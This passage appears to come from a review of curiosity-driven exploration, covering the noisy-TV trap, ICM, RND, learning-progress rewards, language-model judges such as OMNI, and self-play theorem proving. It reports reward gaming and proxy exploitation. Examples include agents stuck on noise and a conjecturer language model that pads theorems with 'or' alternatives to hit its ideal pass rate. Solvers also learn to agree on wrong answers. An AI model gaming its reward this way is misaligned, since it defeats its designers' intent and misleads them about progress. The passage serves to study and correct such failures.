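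*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* describes an agent trained on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward. The agent got through more than 30 percent of the level. It learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying limits an agent to a small, familiar part of the game.

Further training with curiosity on the third level cut the average distance this agent covered there from 319 to 98. The agent could not get past one difficult point and could already predict everything before it, so its reward fell almost to zero and its behaviour slowly degraded. Pathak and colleagues compared this to boredom. It is closer to running out of things to learn than to drift, since the low reward correctly reflected that nothing new was within reach.

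However, ICM's filter lets through noise that the agent can trigger. Suppose the agent has a remote control, and each press switches a television to a random channel. A change of channel is then the best evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the inverse model needs it. The module computes each image's features separately, so it can detect the change only if the features record which channel is on. The forward model then has to predict the next channel, which is impossible. With ten equally likely channels and one feature slot for each, the best prediction is 0.1 in every slot, and the squared error, summed over the slots, stays at 0.9 however long the agent watches. The designers built the filter to keep whatever the agent controls, and that now includes the noise.

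### A television in the maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this directly in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). Pathak was a co-author, so the group was partly testing its own method. They built a nine-room maze, started the agent in the room farthest from the goal, and gave it a reward of 1 for arriving. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but with curiosity it typically learned to reach it every time.

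They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, whether the agent used features from an inverse model or from a network with fixed random weights. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when trained for long enough.

Later descriptions made the result sound worse. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) wrote in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent would eventually stay in front of the television forever. The coin-flip example predicts this for an agent that always maximizes its reward. But a real agent also acts partly at random while it learns, so it sometimes wanders off and finds the goal, which may be worth more than the television if the goal is close enough or curiosity has a low enough weight. The experiment is good evidence that noise can cause score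 mismatch, but weaker evidence that the mismatch lasts.

Burda and colleagues built the television to demonstrate the problem because they had not seen it in their experiments on ordinary games. In those experiments, they trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without using the game's score or a signal that a game had ended. With inverse-model features, the agents scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curiosity-driven agents played both sides in Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator.

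These successes are strong evidence against the claim that curiosity usually leads to noise, but they may partly reflect how people design games. Players like novelty, so designers tend to put it where the player makes progress. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks produces patterns the agent has not seen before, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. The curious agent therefore scores points even though it isn't rewarded for them. Burda and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, and they report that curiosity did worse than random play in a few games. Surprise might be much less connected to usefulness in an environment that nobody designed for a player.

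### Agents that fire at walls

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) compared ICM with the researchers' own method in randomly generated 3D mazes. ICM agents learned to fire a gadget that marks the walls until they ran out of ammunition, although firing it was useless for the task. The researchers had not added this action to cause trouble; it was part of the standard set for these mazes.

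The marks on a wall should be predictable in principle, but Savinov and Lillicrap thought that predicting them required more knowledge of physics than the agent had. If so, the agent's surprise lasted because its model was too weak, as in Schmidhuber's second problem, and the marks did not need to be truly random.

To measure exploration, Savinov and colleagues removed all outside reward and counted how many cells of a grid each agent visited. Their method compares what the agent sees with a memory of the current episode and gives a bonus only for things that would take several steps to reach. The last row shows an agent rewarded directly for visiting new cells, which requires information the other agents don't have. All numbers are averages over 30 training runs.

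| Agent | Coverage with firing | Coverage without firing |
|---|---|---|
| No curiosity | 191 | 217 |
| ICM | 72 | 87 |
| Savinov and colleagues' method | 475 | 492 |
| Direct reward for new cells | 796 | 795 |

ICM covered less than half as much ground as an agent with no curiosity. Its coverage rose early in training and then declined. The decline lasted, so it counts as drift, and coverage was measured independently of ICM's reward. This makes the result some of the clearest evidence of score mismatch in any discovery system. Removing the firing action helped very little. The researchers guessed from videos that the agent then stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes most of the view.

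ICM was the rival method in this comparison, which is a reason for some caution. But Savinov and colleagues first checked that their version of ICM matched the published results in Doom, and they tuned all the methods on the same task. They also reported results more favorable to ICM. When the maze contained a distant goal worth 10 points, ICM averaged 11.2 points per episode, against 8.6 without curiosity. The difference is small relative to the variation between runs, but it suggests that an agent can waste a lot of time on walls and still find the goal as often as one with no curiosity.

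A further experiment, by Savinov and colleagues, fits the theory less well. They covered a quarter of the agent's view with a noisy screen. In one version the noise changed at every step whatever the agent did, and in another it changed only when the agent used a special action. On the task with easier goals, ICM's score fell from 23.8 to 7.7 with the first kind of noise and 7.6 with the second, although its filter should have removed only the first kind.

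Much of this decline probably had nothing to do with curiosity, because the agent without curiosity also did worse, falling from 27.0 to 11.6 and 9.8. The screen may have made the maze harder to see. On the task with distant goals, however, uncontrollable noise did not affect the agent without curiosity, which stayed at 8.7, while ICM fell from 11.2 to 6.0. This noise seems to have hurt ICM in particular, although the module's designers had meant it to ignore such noise. One possible reason is that tuning gave the inverse model, which filters out the noise, only 4 percent of the weight in training the module, compared with 80 percent in the original experiments.

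### Random network distillation and the skulls

Random network distillation, or RND, gets rid of coin flips by changing what the agent has to predict. Burda and colleagues start with a target network that has fixed random weights and turns each image into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, sees the same image and learns to produce the same numbers:

reward = ‖predictor's output − target's output‖²

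The numbers have no meaning, but the predictor only learns to reproduce them accurately for images similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates that an image is unfamiliar. Suppose the target's output is 0.3 for a screen showing heads and 0.9 for tails. The predictor is given the screen after the flip, so it only needs to learn two fixed numbers. As it learns them, the reward for watching the coin falls towards zero, even though nobody can predict the next flip.

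To compare methods, the researchers trained agents on six Atari games with rare rewards. All the agents received the game's score, and two groups also received a curiosity bonus, one from RND and the other from a forward model's error. The table gives their average scores at the end of training.

| Game | No curiosity | Forward-model error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
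| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game was running with "sticky actions", so it sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Researchers use this setting to stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves, not to demonstrate the problem with noise. Near the boundary between the rooms, the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it across and change the whole screen. Similar behaviour appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall!.

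This is another case of score mismatch, and a serious one, since the agent scored less than a sixth as much as one with no curiosity. Score mismatch describes it better than loophole finding, even though the reward came from a feature of the simulator, because the sticky actions were deliberate and worked as intended, and surprise was all the agent gained from them. The same bonus worked well in Venture, where the agent without curiosity scored nothing and the forward-model agent beat the average human.

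RND did much better in Montezuma's Revenge. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one run visited all 24 and completed the level once. Even with no reward from the game, RND agents consistently found more than half of the rooms. To the researchers' knowledge, RND was the first method to beat the average human score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

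But once RND agents had collected all the game rewards they could reliably get, they often kept returning to dangerous objects, a habit that Burda and colleagues called "dancing with skulls". The agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggested that such moments are hard to achieve and so remain rare in the agents' experience, which leaves the predictor relatively bad at them.

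If this is right, the habit is another case of score mismatch, but it doesn't depend on randomness. The agent correctly found situations that were rare in its training data, but they weren't worth revisiting. The mismatch was mild because the agent had usually collected the available points first.

The same agents also failed in a way that was not drift. To finish the first level, a player has to open two final doors. Each door uses up a key, and there are only four keys for six doors, so the player must leave two easier doors closed, even though opening them would bring an immediate reward. RND agents rarely left them closed. Burda and colleagues concluded that the bonus was enough for exploring the consequences of short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not for planning over a long period.

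## Do rewards for learning progress or novelty keep exploration on course?

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent when its prediction error falls, which makes noise much less attractive to the agent. But the agent can still make steady progress on things nobody wants it to learn, such as endless small variations on one task. Researchers have tried to prevent this by rewarding novelty and by asking a language model what people would find interesting. The language models helped in small tests, but those tests did little to challenge the models' judgement.

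### Rewarding the fall in error

A learning-progress reward is the amount by which the error has fallen since the last visit. In the example of the corridor that always shows 1 and the screen that shows a coin flip, the rewards are:

| Visit | Error in the corridor | Reward in the corridor | Error at the screen | Reward at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | none yet | 0.25 | none yet |
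| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0156 | 0.0469 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.25 | 0 |

The rewards in the corridor add up to at most 0.25 however long the agent stays, because the error can't fall below zero. The rewards at the screen add up to zero, so the agent has no reason to settle in either place. This holds only if the agent loses as much reward when the error rises as it gains when the error falls by the same amount. If the reward ignored rises, an agent could earn it indefinitely by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing.

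Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later used the same idea for robots that choose for themselves what to practise. The fall in error is hard to measure because errors vary from one observation to the next. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 at the screen instead of 0.5. Its squared error is then 0.16 or 0.36, depending on the coin, so on a quarter of visits the error seems to fall by 0.2 although the model has learned nothing. Equally frequent rises cancel these false falls on average, but may not over a few visits.

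The obvious method is to save the previous version of the model and test both versions on whatever the agent has just seen. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, instead train a second network to predict how large the previous version's error would have been on average. They call the method Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM:

reward = expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version

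The abstract of *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, calls this reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, a measure of how far new data has changed a model's beliefs. The paper's theorem proves the weaker result that, under simplifying assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and each is zero when the other is.

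A logarithmic reward favours improving predictions that are already good. In the corridor, the squared error falls to a quarter of its value on every visit, so its logarithm falls by about 1.39 each time and the reward would never decline. Real networks eventually stop improving, which limits this effect but does not remove it.

In the simplest test, a picture of a handwritten 0 always led to the same picture, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A harder test used a simulated car on a hill, with an extra control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. Hou and colleagues divided the possible combinations of the car's position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many bins each agent visited.

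| Source of the reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from earlier states (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Distance from earlier states (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation (RND) | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-model curiosity (ICM) | 90.9% | 12.8% |

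ICM's collapse was to be expected, because the agent could trigger this noise itself. LPM lost the least, but four methods beat it when there was no noise. Its six-point lead in the noisy version may be luck, since each method had only five runs and LPM's results had a spread of nearly 15 points.

Results in a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states were similar. LPM reached the most states when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when the idle action displayed a random photograph (1,340). EDT was slightly ahead without noise, with 1,276. The runner-up averaged about 1,252 across the three versions, so noise can't have hurt every rival badly. On three Atari games, each with and without noise, LPM had the best score in four of the six comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least twice as many.

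### Separating noise from ignorance

Another group of methods keeps prediction error as the reward but tries to remove the part that is impossible to predict. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), an early draft of this work, says this is difficult because an agent can observe only its total error, not how much of it comes from noise.

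Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the noise and subtract it. ("Aleatoric" means due to chance.) Their network predicts the next observation and also how much that observation is likely to vary:

reward = squared error − η × predicted variance

The designers choose the weight η. At the coin-flip screen, the network learns to predict 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is zero. A network could make its errors count for less in training by predicting a huge variance everywhere, so the training penalizes large predicted variances. A second setting, λ, controls the strength of this penalty.

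Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tested rival methods, and several were easier to trap than people had assumed. RND did well in a small world of connected rooms until the researchers added an action that filled half the view with random values. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an action that displayed random photographs trapped RND, ICM and agents that seek disagreement among several models. RND soon learns random events with few outcomes, such as coin flips, but a television with a huge supply of different pictures can always show one that the predictor hasn't seen.

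Subtracting the noise worked in all these environments, but how well it worked depended on the settings. In the connected rooms, an agent with λ = 0.1 visited 100 states without the noise and 92 with it, while an agent with λ = 1 visited 85 without the noise and only five with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of noise are less reliable for unfamiliar observations, which are what an exploring agent is looking for. This may be why the method did so badly in Hou and colleagues' car test, where it is the row labelled "error minus predicted noise".

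The researchers also found an unplanned trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the banks move to random places whenever the player leaves a maze and the player can't predict when dynamite will explode. An ICM agent with no other reward kept going in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite. The noise-subtracting agent learned that the police leave it alone if it never robs a bank, so it could drive around indefinitely. It explored very well, which is what the researchers were measuring, but played the game very badly.

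*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) avoids estimating the noise. Its example is a bet on a hidden die roll. A player who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die showed one to five. That fact and the rules explain the loss, so a player who understands the game has nothing to learn from betting again.

To imitate this reasoning, one network takes a state, an action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers called the hindsight. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and the hindsight, and the agent earns reward when the reconstruction is poor. Training penalizes hindsight that depends on the state or action, because otherwise the first network could copy the whole outcome into the hindsight, making every reconstruction perfect and leaving the agent with no reward. The hindsight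 can therefore record how the coin landed but not that the corridor shows 1, so the second network has to learn what the corridor shows.

Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, an existing curiosity method. In a maze where one action produced random pixels, the original agent chose that action endlessly, while the new one explored as well as it did without the noise. They also tested both agents in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, the setting where an earlier agent had ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The original made almost no progress there on curiosity alone, while the new version found most of the rooms. The new version also improved results in a large majority of the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, although with only one run per game.

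### Endless progress on trivial things

Suppose a building has an unlimited number of corridors, each with a 0 or a 1 painted at random on its wall. The numbers never change, so they aren't noise. An agent rewarded for learning progress can get a reward of up to 0.25 in each corridor and then move on to the next. It can do this indefinitely while learning only a list of numbers.

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. They measured the problem in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. They picked 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood, and added 90 dull repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible tasks. A training program that favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing ignored the impossible tasks and taught the agent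 55 of the others, but only nine of those were tasks the researchers had picked as interesting.

This is score mismatch, because the agent made real progress and the score measured it correctly, but it is much milder than getting stuck in front of a television. An agent that practised tasks at random learned only three of the interesting ones, so rewarding learning progress slowed the agent down only compared with a better way of choosing tasks.

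One possible answer is to reward difference. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who both worked on *OMNI*, had earlier developed novelty search, an evolutionary method that ignores the goal and selects whatever behaves least like anything seen before. A behaviour's score is typically its average distance from the most similar earlier behaviours. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour might be where it ends up. If the three nearest earlier endpoints are 1, 2 and 6 metres away, the robot scores 3.

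Lehman and Stanley argue against fixed objectives because the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble the goal. In a maze, for example, a dead end might lie two metres from the exit, while the correct route first leads ten metres away from the exit. A search that rewards closeness to the exit favours robots that end up in the dead end and discards those that have started along the correct route. Novelty search eventually leaves the dead end because it stops rewarding robots for ending up there once enough others have done so.

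Rewarding novelty works well in a maze, where an agent can end up in only a limited number of places. In a kitchen, moving a fork by a centimetre produces an arrangement nobody has seen before, and whether it counts as new depends on the distance measure the designers chose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could exploit a novelty measure by producing many trivial solutions that differ only superficially. HR's novelty score had the same weakness with arbitrary sets of numbers.

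### Asking a language model what people would find interesting

Zhang and colleagues concluded that hand-written formulas for interestingness will always have exploitable gaps, and that a language model might do better because people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring. Their method, OMNI ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness"), uses GPT-3 or GPT-4 to identify which tasks would be interesting to learn next, given a list of what the agent can already do. The training program still gives more weight to tasks with high learning progress, but it multiplies the weight of any task the model labels boring by 0.001.

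The table gives the median number of tasks agents learned over ten runs. BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, and AI2-THOR is a simulated kitchen with unlimited possible tasks.

| Test | Random choice | Learning progress | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, all 105 possible tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
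| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the agent that concentrated on interesting tasks also learned more of the dull ones, presumably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood needs to learn little more to collect seven. The AI2-THOR result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 wrote the tasks for OMNI, whereas the learning-progress agent had to choose from randomly generated ones, most of which were too difficult. The large gap may therefore be due more to GPT-4's ability to judge which tasks are feasible than to its ability to judge which are interesting.

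Crafter is the cleanest comparison, but it was an easy test of the language model. The researchers had made the dull tasks by adding a number to the interesting ones, and a one-line rule could have removed them. OMNI also handled synonyms ("gather wood") and pairs of tasks joined together. These are much easier to spot than the variants of theorems in Gangloff's study.

OMNI's judge was used to filter tasks, and no part of the system was trained to get favorable ratings from it, so OMNI did not test whether the judge could be exploited either. Zhang and colleagues expect such training to cause trouble, citing Goodhart's law. If a task generator learned to write whatever the judge rated as interesting, the ratings might stop being a good guide to what is interesting. The researchers suggest regularly updating the judge with human ratings, which would bring back some of the human work that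 OMNI was meant to save.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), language models also invent the tasks. One model describes a new task in words, and another writes the code for a simulated world and its reward. A judge then compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive, and a simulated robot tries to learn it. Both successes and failures go into the archive, which influences later proposals. For example, after the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing anything across them.

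The researchers compared the full system with two reduced versions. One had no archive, and the other left out both the request for interesting tasks and the step that judged them. The full system produced a significantly more varied set of tasks than either version. It also scored significantly higher on a measure of progress that counts the new, solvable tasks a language model rates as interesting.

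Both results need some caution. The measure of progress relies on the same kind of judge that the system uses to choose its tasks, so it would miss any errors the two judges share. The measure of variety avoids this problem because it compares the tasks' text and code numerically, but Faldor and colleagues ran each version only three times. If the test used one value per run, even a perfect separation between the versions would occur by chance one time in 20.

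The judge may also have contributed less than the design suggests. In the run that Faldor and colleagues illustrate, it rejected one task out of 23, so most of the selection must have happened when the first model wrote its proposals. The system's automatic test of whether the robot had succeeded matched people's judgments only 72.7 percent of the time, so some of the successes in the archive were probably failures. Faldor and colleagues leave open whether the system's taste would generalize beyond the human writing it came from.

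### Predicting how much is left to learn

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, doubt that such rewards would keep exploration on course. They define interestingness as the compression progress expected if a system works on something for longer. Compression progress is a fall in the combined length of the system's model and the data described using that model.

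Counting the model's length solves the problem of the painted corridors. Memorizing a random 0 or 1 saves one bit in describing the corridor but adds one bit to the model, so the total stays the same. But if every third corridor showed a 1, discovering that rule would shorten the description of all of them. Ordinary learning progress rewards both memorizing random digits and discovering rules, because it ignores the model's length.

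The word "expect" matters because a system finds out how much it has learned only after spending the effort. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore asked whether past progress predicts future progress, using the mathematics of shortest possible computer programs. Suppose the last drop in total length came with a model of m bits, and the system has since searched all models shorter than t bits. Under two of the three assumptions they tried about what data the world contains, the probability of another drop is roughly

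2^−(t − m)

A gap of three bits gives a probability of one in eight, and a gap of ten bits gives one in 1,024, if we ignore a correction that can be large when the gap is short. How recently the last drop came matters far more than its size or the number of earlier drops. Many practical methods instead rely mainly on the size of recent progress.

The two assumptions predict different amounts of progress. The first is that data is the result of random typing. The second is that data is the output of a randomly typed program, which makes hidden patterns more common. If the best description so far is 21 bits longer than the largest model searched, another drop in description length is about 20 times as likely under the second assumption, and the expected progress is about 105 times as large. A third assumption also penalizes programs that run for a long time, and under it further progress is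 very unlikely.

These results concern running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems. They ran about 120 million programs in one, 34 million in another and 2.3 billion in the third, each for up to 100,000 steps. Recent progress again predicted further progress, and predictions under the third assumption were less pessimistic than in theory. This is good evidence about the output of tiny programs, but no agent used the measure to choose its work in these experiments. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the whole history of progress to matter in richly structured subjects such as biology.

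They accept that OMNI works in practice, but object that it relies on what a person would want to learn next, which may not suit a machine that learns differently and has different knowledge. A language model also has no special access to what it is about to learn. They think it is unclear how well a model could tell a promising direction from a dead end in areas that people have not explored. The argument is plausible, though they did not test it, and Schmidhuber has been promoting compression progress as the alternative since 2006.

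The objection is strongest if the aim is a machine that learns as much as possible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber say that regularities may keep appearing at every level of the Mandelbrot set, an infinitely detailed geometric figure. An agent could make compression progress there for a very long time. But if its designers had wanted new medicines, it would have drifted from their intent as surely as the agent in front of the television. A judge with ordinary human taste would have been more likely to notice.

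## What happens when a language model sets its own training problems?

Language models that write proofs or programs learn by attempting problems, but they learn nothing from a problem they never solve, because no attempt earns a reward. In asymmetric self-play, a conjecturer model writes easier problems for a solver model, and both learn from the results. A computer can check the solver's answers, but the conjecturer needs a score for the quality of its problems. Most systems base this score on how often the solver succeeds. In one long training run, this score led the conjecturer to write long, messy theorems that did little to help the solver.

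Researchers usually want the solver to master a fixed set of hard problems, so they can check for drift by counting how many it has solved.

### A reward that depends only on the pass rate

The solver earns 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the solver eight attempts at each new problem and calculate the pass rate s, the share of attempts that succeed. The conjecturer's reward is:

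reward = 1 − s if at least one attempt succeeds, and 0 otherwise

They also give no reward for the easiest 30 percent of problems in each batch. Very hard problems usually earn nothing because all eight attempts fail, even though the formula seems to favour them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the average reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, ignoring the rule about easy problems.

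| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all eight fail | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.07 |
| 12.5% | 34% | 0.53 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 90% | almost 0 | 0.10 |

The conjecturer therefore gets the most reward for problems that the solver proves about a quarter of the time. This is sensible because the solver can learn from its successes on these problems and still has room to improve, so the pass rate is a rough proxy for learning progress.

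However, the pass rate contains no information about what a problem is good for. Suppose the solver is trying to prove that no fraction has a square equal to 2, and the conjecturer offers two theorems:

- If n² is even, then n is even.
- If n is an even number above 7 and x lies between 0 and 1, then n² + x is greater than 50, or n is prime, or x³ = 2, or n + 1 is a multiple of 5.

The first is a key step in the usual proof. The second is true because its first alternative always holds, but it does not help prove the target. If the solver proves each theorem in two of its eight attempts, each earns 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

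### Minimo, STP and Absolute Zero

Gabriel Poesia and three colleagues built Minimo in 2024. It starts from the axioms of a small area of mathematics, such as arithmetic or group theory, and trains a model from scratch to write conjectures that are hard but provable. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, report that Minimo's conjectures tended to get longer and more complicated rather than deeper. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* adds a test to Minimo's loop that would distinguish between the two theorems above. The test scores a theorem by whether later proofs reuse it and whether it makes other proofs more likely to succeed.

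The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) starts from a language model that already knows some mathematics. Dong and Ma (2025) show in *STP* why such a model needs easier problems. At one stage of training, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts to prove about 79,000 unproved theorems were correct, so training on the successes had almost no effect. By contrast, the solver proved at least 47 percent of the conjectures STP generated.

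STP's conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related theorem. Dong and Ma train it on conjectures that the solver proved in one to eight of 32 attempts, provided the proof used the lemma. They discard the 20 percent of these with the shortest proofs relative to their statements, using a version of the ratio that Gangloff tested. They then give more weight to conjectures that resemble theorems the solver has yet to prove. After 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5 percent of its main training set, compared with 13.2 percent for the best earlier method.

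The proof-length rule would probably remove the useless theorem above, which has a long statement and a short proof. But it always removes the worst fifth, so if all the conjectures became messier, four fifths would still pass. Even one of the three conjectures that Dong and Ma picked to illustrate STP's quality is odd. It states that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the theorem STP started from implies that the remainder is 0. They concede that it is unlikely to appear in any dataset, but suggest it may help the model connect algebra with number theory. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) lists another weakness of STP, that its conjectures tend to cluster on certain topics even when the starting theorems are varied.

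Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and co-workers introduced in 2025, applies self-play to programs and needs no starting set of problems. In one kind of task, the model writes a program and an input, then tries to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct answer. Bailey and colleagues list it among the systems that reward a problem based only on its pass rate.

### How the conjecturer came to write messy theorems

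Bailey and colleagues tested whether self-play keeps working in runs much longer than earlier ones. They used 3,323 target theorems written in Lean, from school to university level, and an open model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, the conjecturer received every target that the solver had not yet proved and wrote one simpler, related theorem for each. The solver then attempted every target and every new theorem eight times.

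In one version, the conjecturer's only reward was the pass-rate formula. After the solver had made about 4 million attempts, the conjecturer began producing many more theorems that the solver could learn from. Training was going well, judged by the conjecturer's score.

The theorems had become artificially complex. Bailey and colleagues found that the share of conclusions offering alternatives joined by "or" rose above 80 percent, compared with less than 10 percent among the targets, and that the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. The extra training material did not lead to more solved targets.

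This was score mismatch, because the theorems that scored well were not the useful ones. Lean checked the proofs correctly, and the conjecturer did not interfere with its reward. The change also lasted, and the researchers could compare the conjecturer's output with the solver's progress on the targets.

They don't explain why the conjecturer settled on strings of alternatives, but its reward suggests a reason. Suppose a theorem offers four alternatives, the solver can prove only one of them, and it picks one at random. It will succeed a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the pass rate that earns the conjecturer the most reward. The conjecturer could therefore easily adjust a theorem's difficulty by adding or removing alternatives, without finding any new mathematics.

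### What the Guide scores and how much it helps

Bailey and colleagues' solution, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role called the Guide. This is another copy of the starting model, which compares each new theorem with its target and rates it:

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance is scored from 0 to 5. Complexity is scored from 0, for a single clear conclusion, to 4, for a confusing mix of unrelated alternatives. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. The conjecturer's reward is the pass-rate reward multiplied by the Guide score, rescaled within each batch.

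Under this rubric, the theorem about even squares should get 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, for a reward of 0.75 × 8 = 6 before rescaling. The theorem with four unrelated alternatives should get nothing.

With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about as short as the targets and rarely had alternatives in their conclusions. The researchers fitted a curve to each run to estimate what share of the targets the solver would eventually prove.

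| Version | What happened to the new theorems | Targets eventually solved |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | They stayed short and clear | 67.1% |
| No Guide | They became long and complicated | 65.5% |
| Conjecturer that does not learn | The solver soon mastered most of them | Fewer than with no Guide |
| No Guide, and targets hidden from the conjecturer | They were difficult but did not help | No more than without self-play |

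For 3,323 targets, the estimates come to about 2,230 with the Guide and 2,177 without it, a gain of 53. The gain is uncertain. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve for the main run to random halves of its data, the estimate varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 percent. If the other estimate is equally uncertain, the gap is only about one standard deviation. The version with the Guide led throughout, which adds some support for a real gain, although a running total tends to preserve an early lead. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the conjecturer's drift did much damage, although it is strong evidence that the drift occurred.

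Showing the conjecturer the targets seems to have mattered more than the Guide. A conjecturer that was not shown them produced plenty of difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than one trained on the targets alone. Even the drifting conjecturer was more useful than one that did not learn, because the solver quickly exhausted what the fixed conjecturer could offer. Stopping the conjecturer from learning would therefore have been a poor way to prevent drift here.

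Self-play training can also break down, without any drift, when the solver becomes too predictable. With a different training method, the solver's attempts at a problem became almost identical, so nearly always either all of them succeeded or all of them failed. The conjecturer received no reward in either case, and it stopped learning.

### Keeping broken problems out of training

Lean can verify a proof with certainty, but many programs have no single correct output. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such problems enter self-play. They separated the data gate, which selects new problems for training, from reward grounding, which is whether the reward depends on the true answer.

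A single model with 4 billion parameters both wrote Python programs and predicted what they would print. The strict gate admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. A grounded solver earned reward for matching the actual output. An ungrounded solver answered each problem 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the 16 that agreed with it. If 12 of the answers were "7", each of those 12 earned 0.75, whether or not the program printed 7.

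The conjecturer earned more when the solver failed. The solver's answer was judged against either the program's actual output (grounded) or the output the conjecturer claimed (ungrounded). Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, in which every accepted program produces one whole number. The table gives the solver's accuracy after training. Before training, its accuracy was about 14 percent in Python and 53 percent in the tiny language.

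| Conjecturer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | Strict | 71% | 61% |
| Grounded | Ungrounded | Strict | 67% | 63% |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | Strict | 67% | 60% |
| Grounded | Grounded | None | 0.2% | 50% |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | None | 0.6% | 58% |
| Grounded | Ungrounded | None | 0.2% | 38% |
| Ungrounded | Ungrounded | None | 0.7% | 18% |

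Training worked under every combination of rewards tested when the gate was in place, but in Python every combination failed without it. Ungrounded solvers learned to agree on wrong answers, and within about 200 steps their reward was close to its maximum while their accuracy was close to zero.

Grounded solvers failed for a different reason. Training filled up with programs whose output could change between runs, for instance because it depended on the order in which Python stored a set. No solver can reliably predict such an output, so the conjecturer is rewarded as much for randomness as for difficulty. Television static similarly rewards a curious agent. The tiny language has no such programs, which explains why grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy there.

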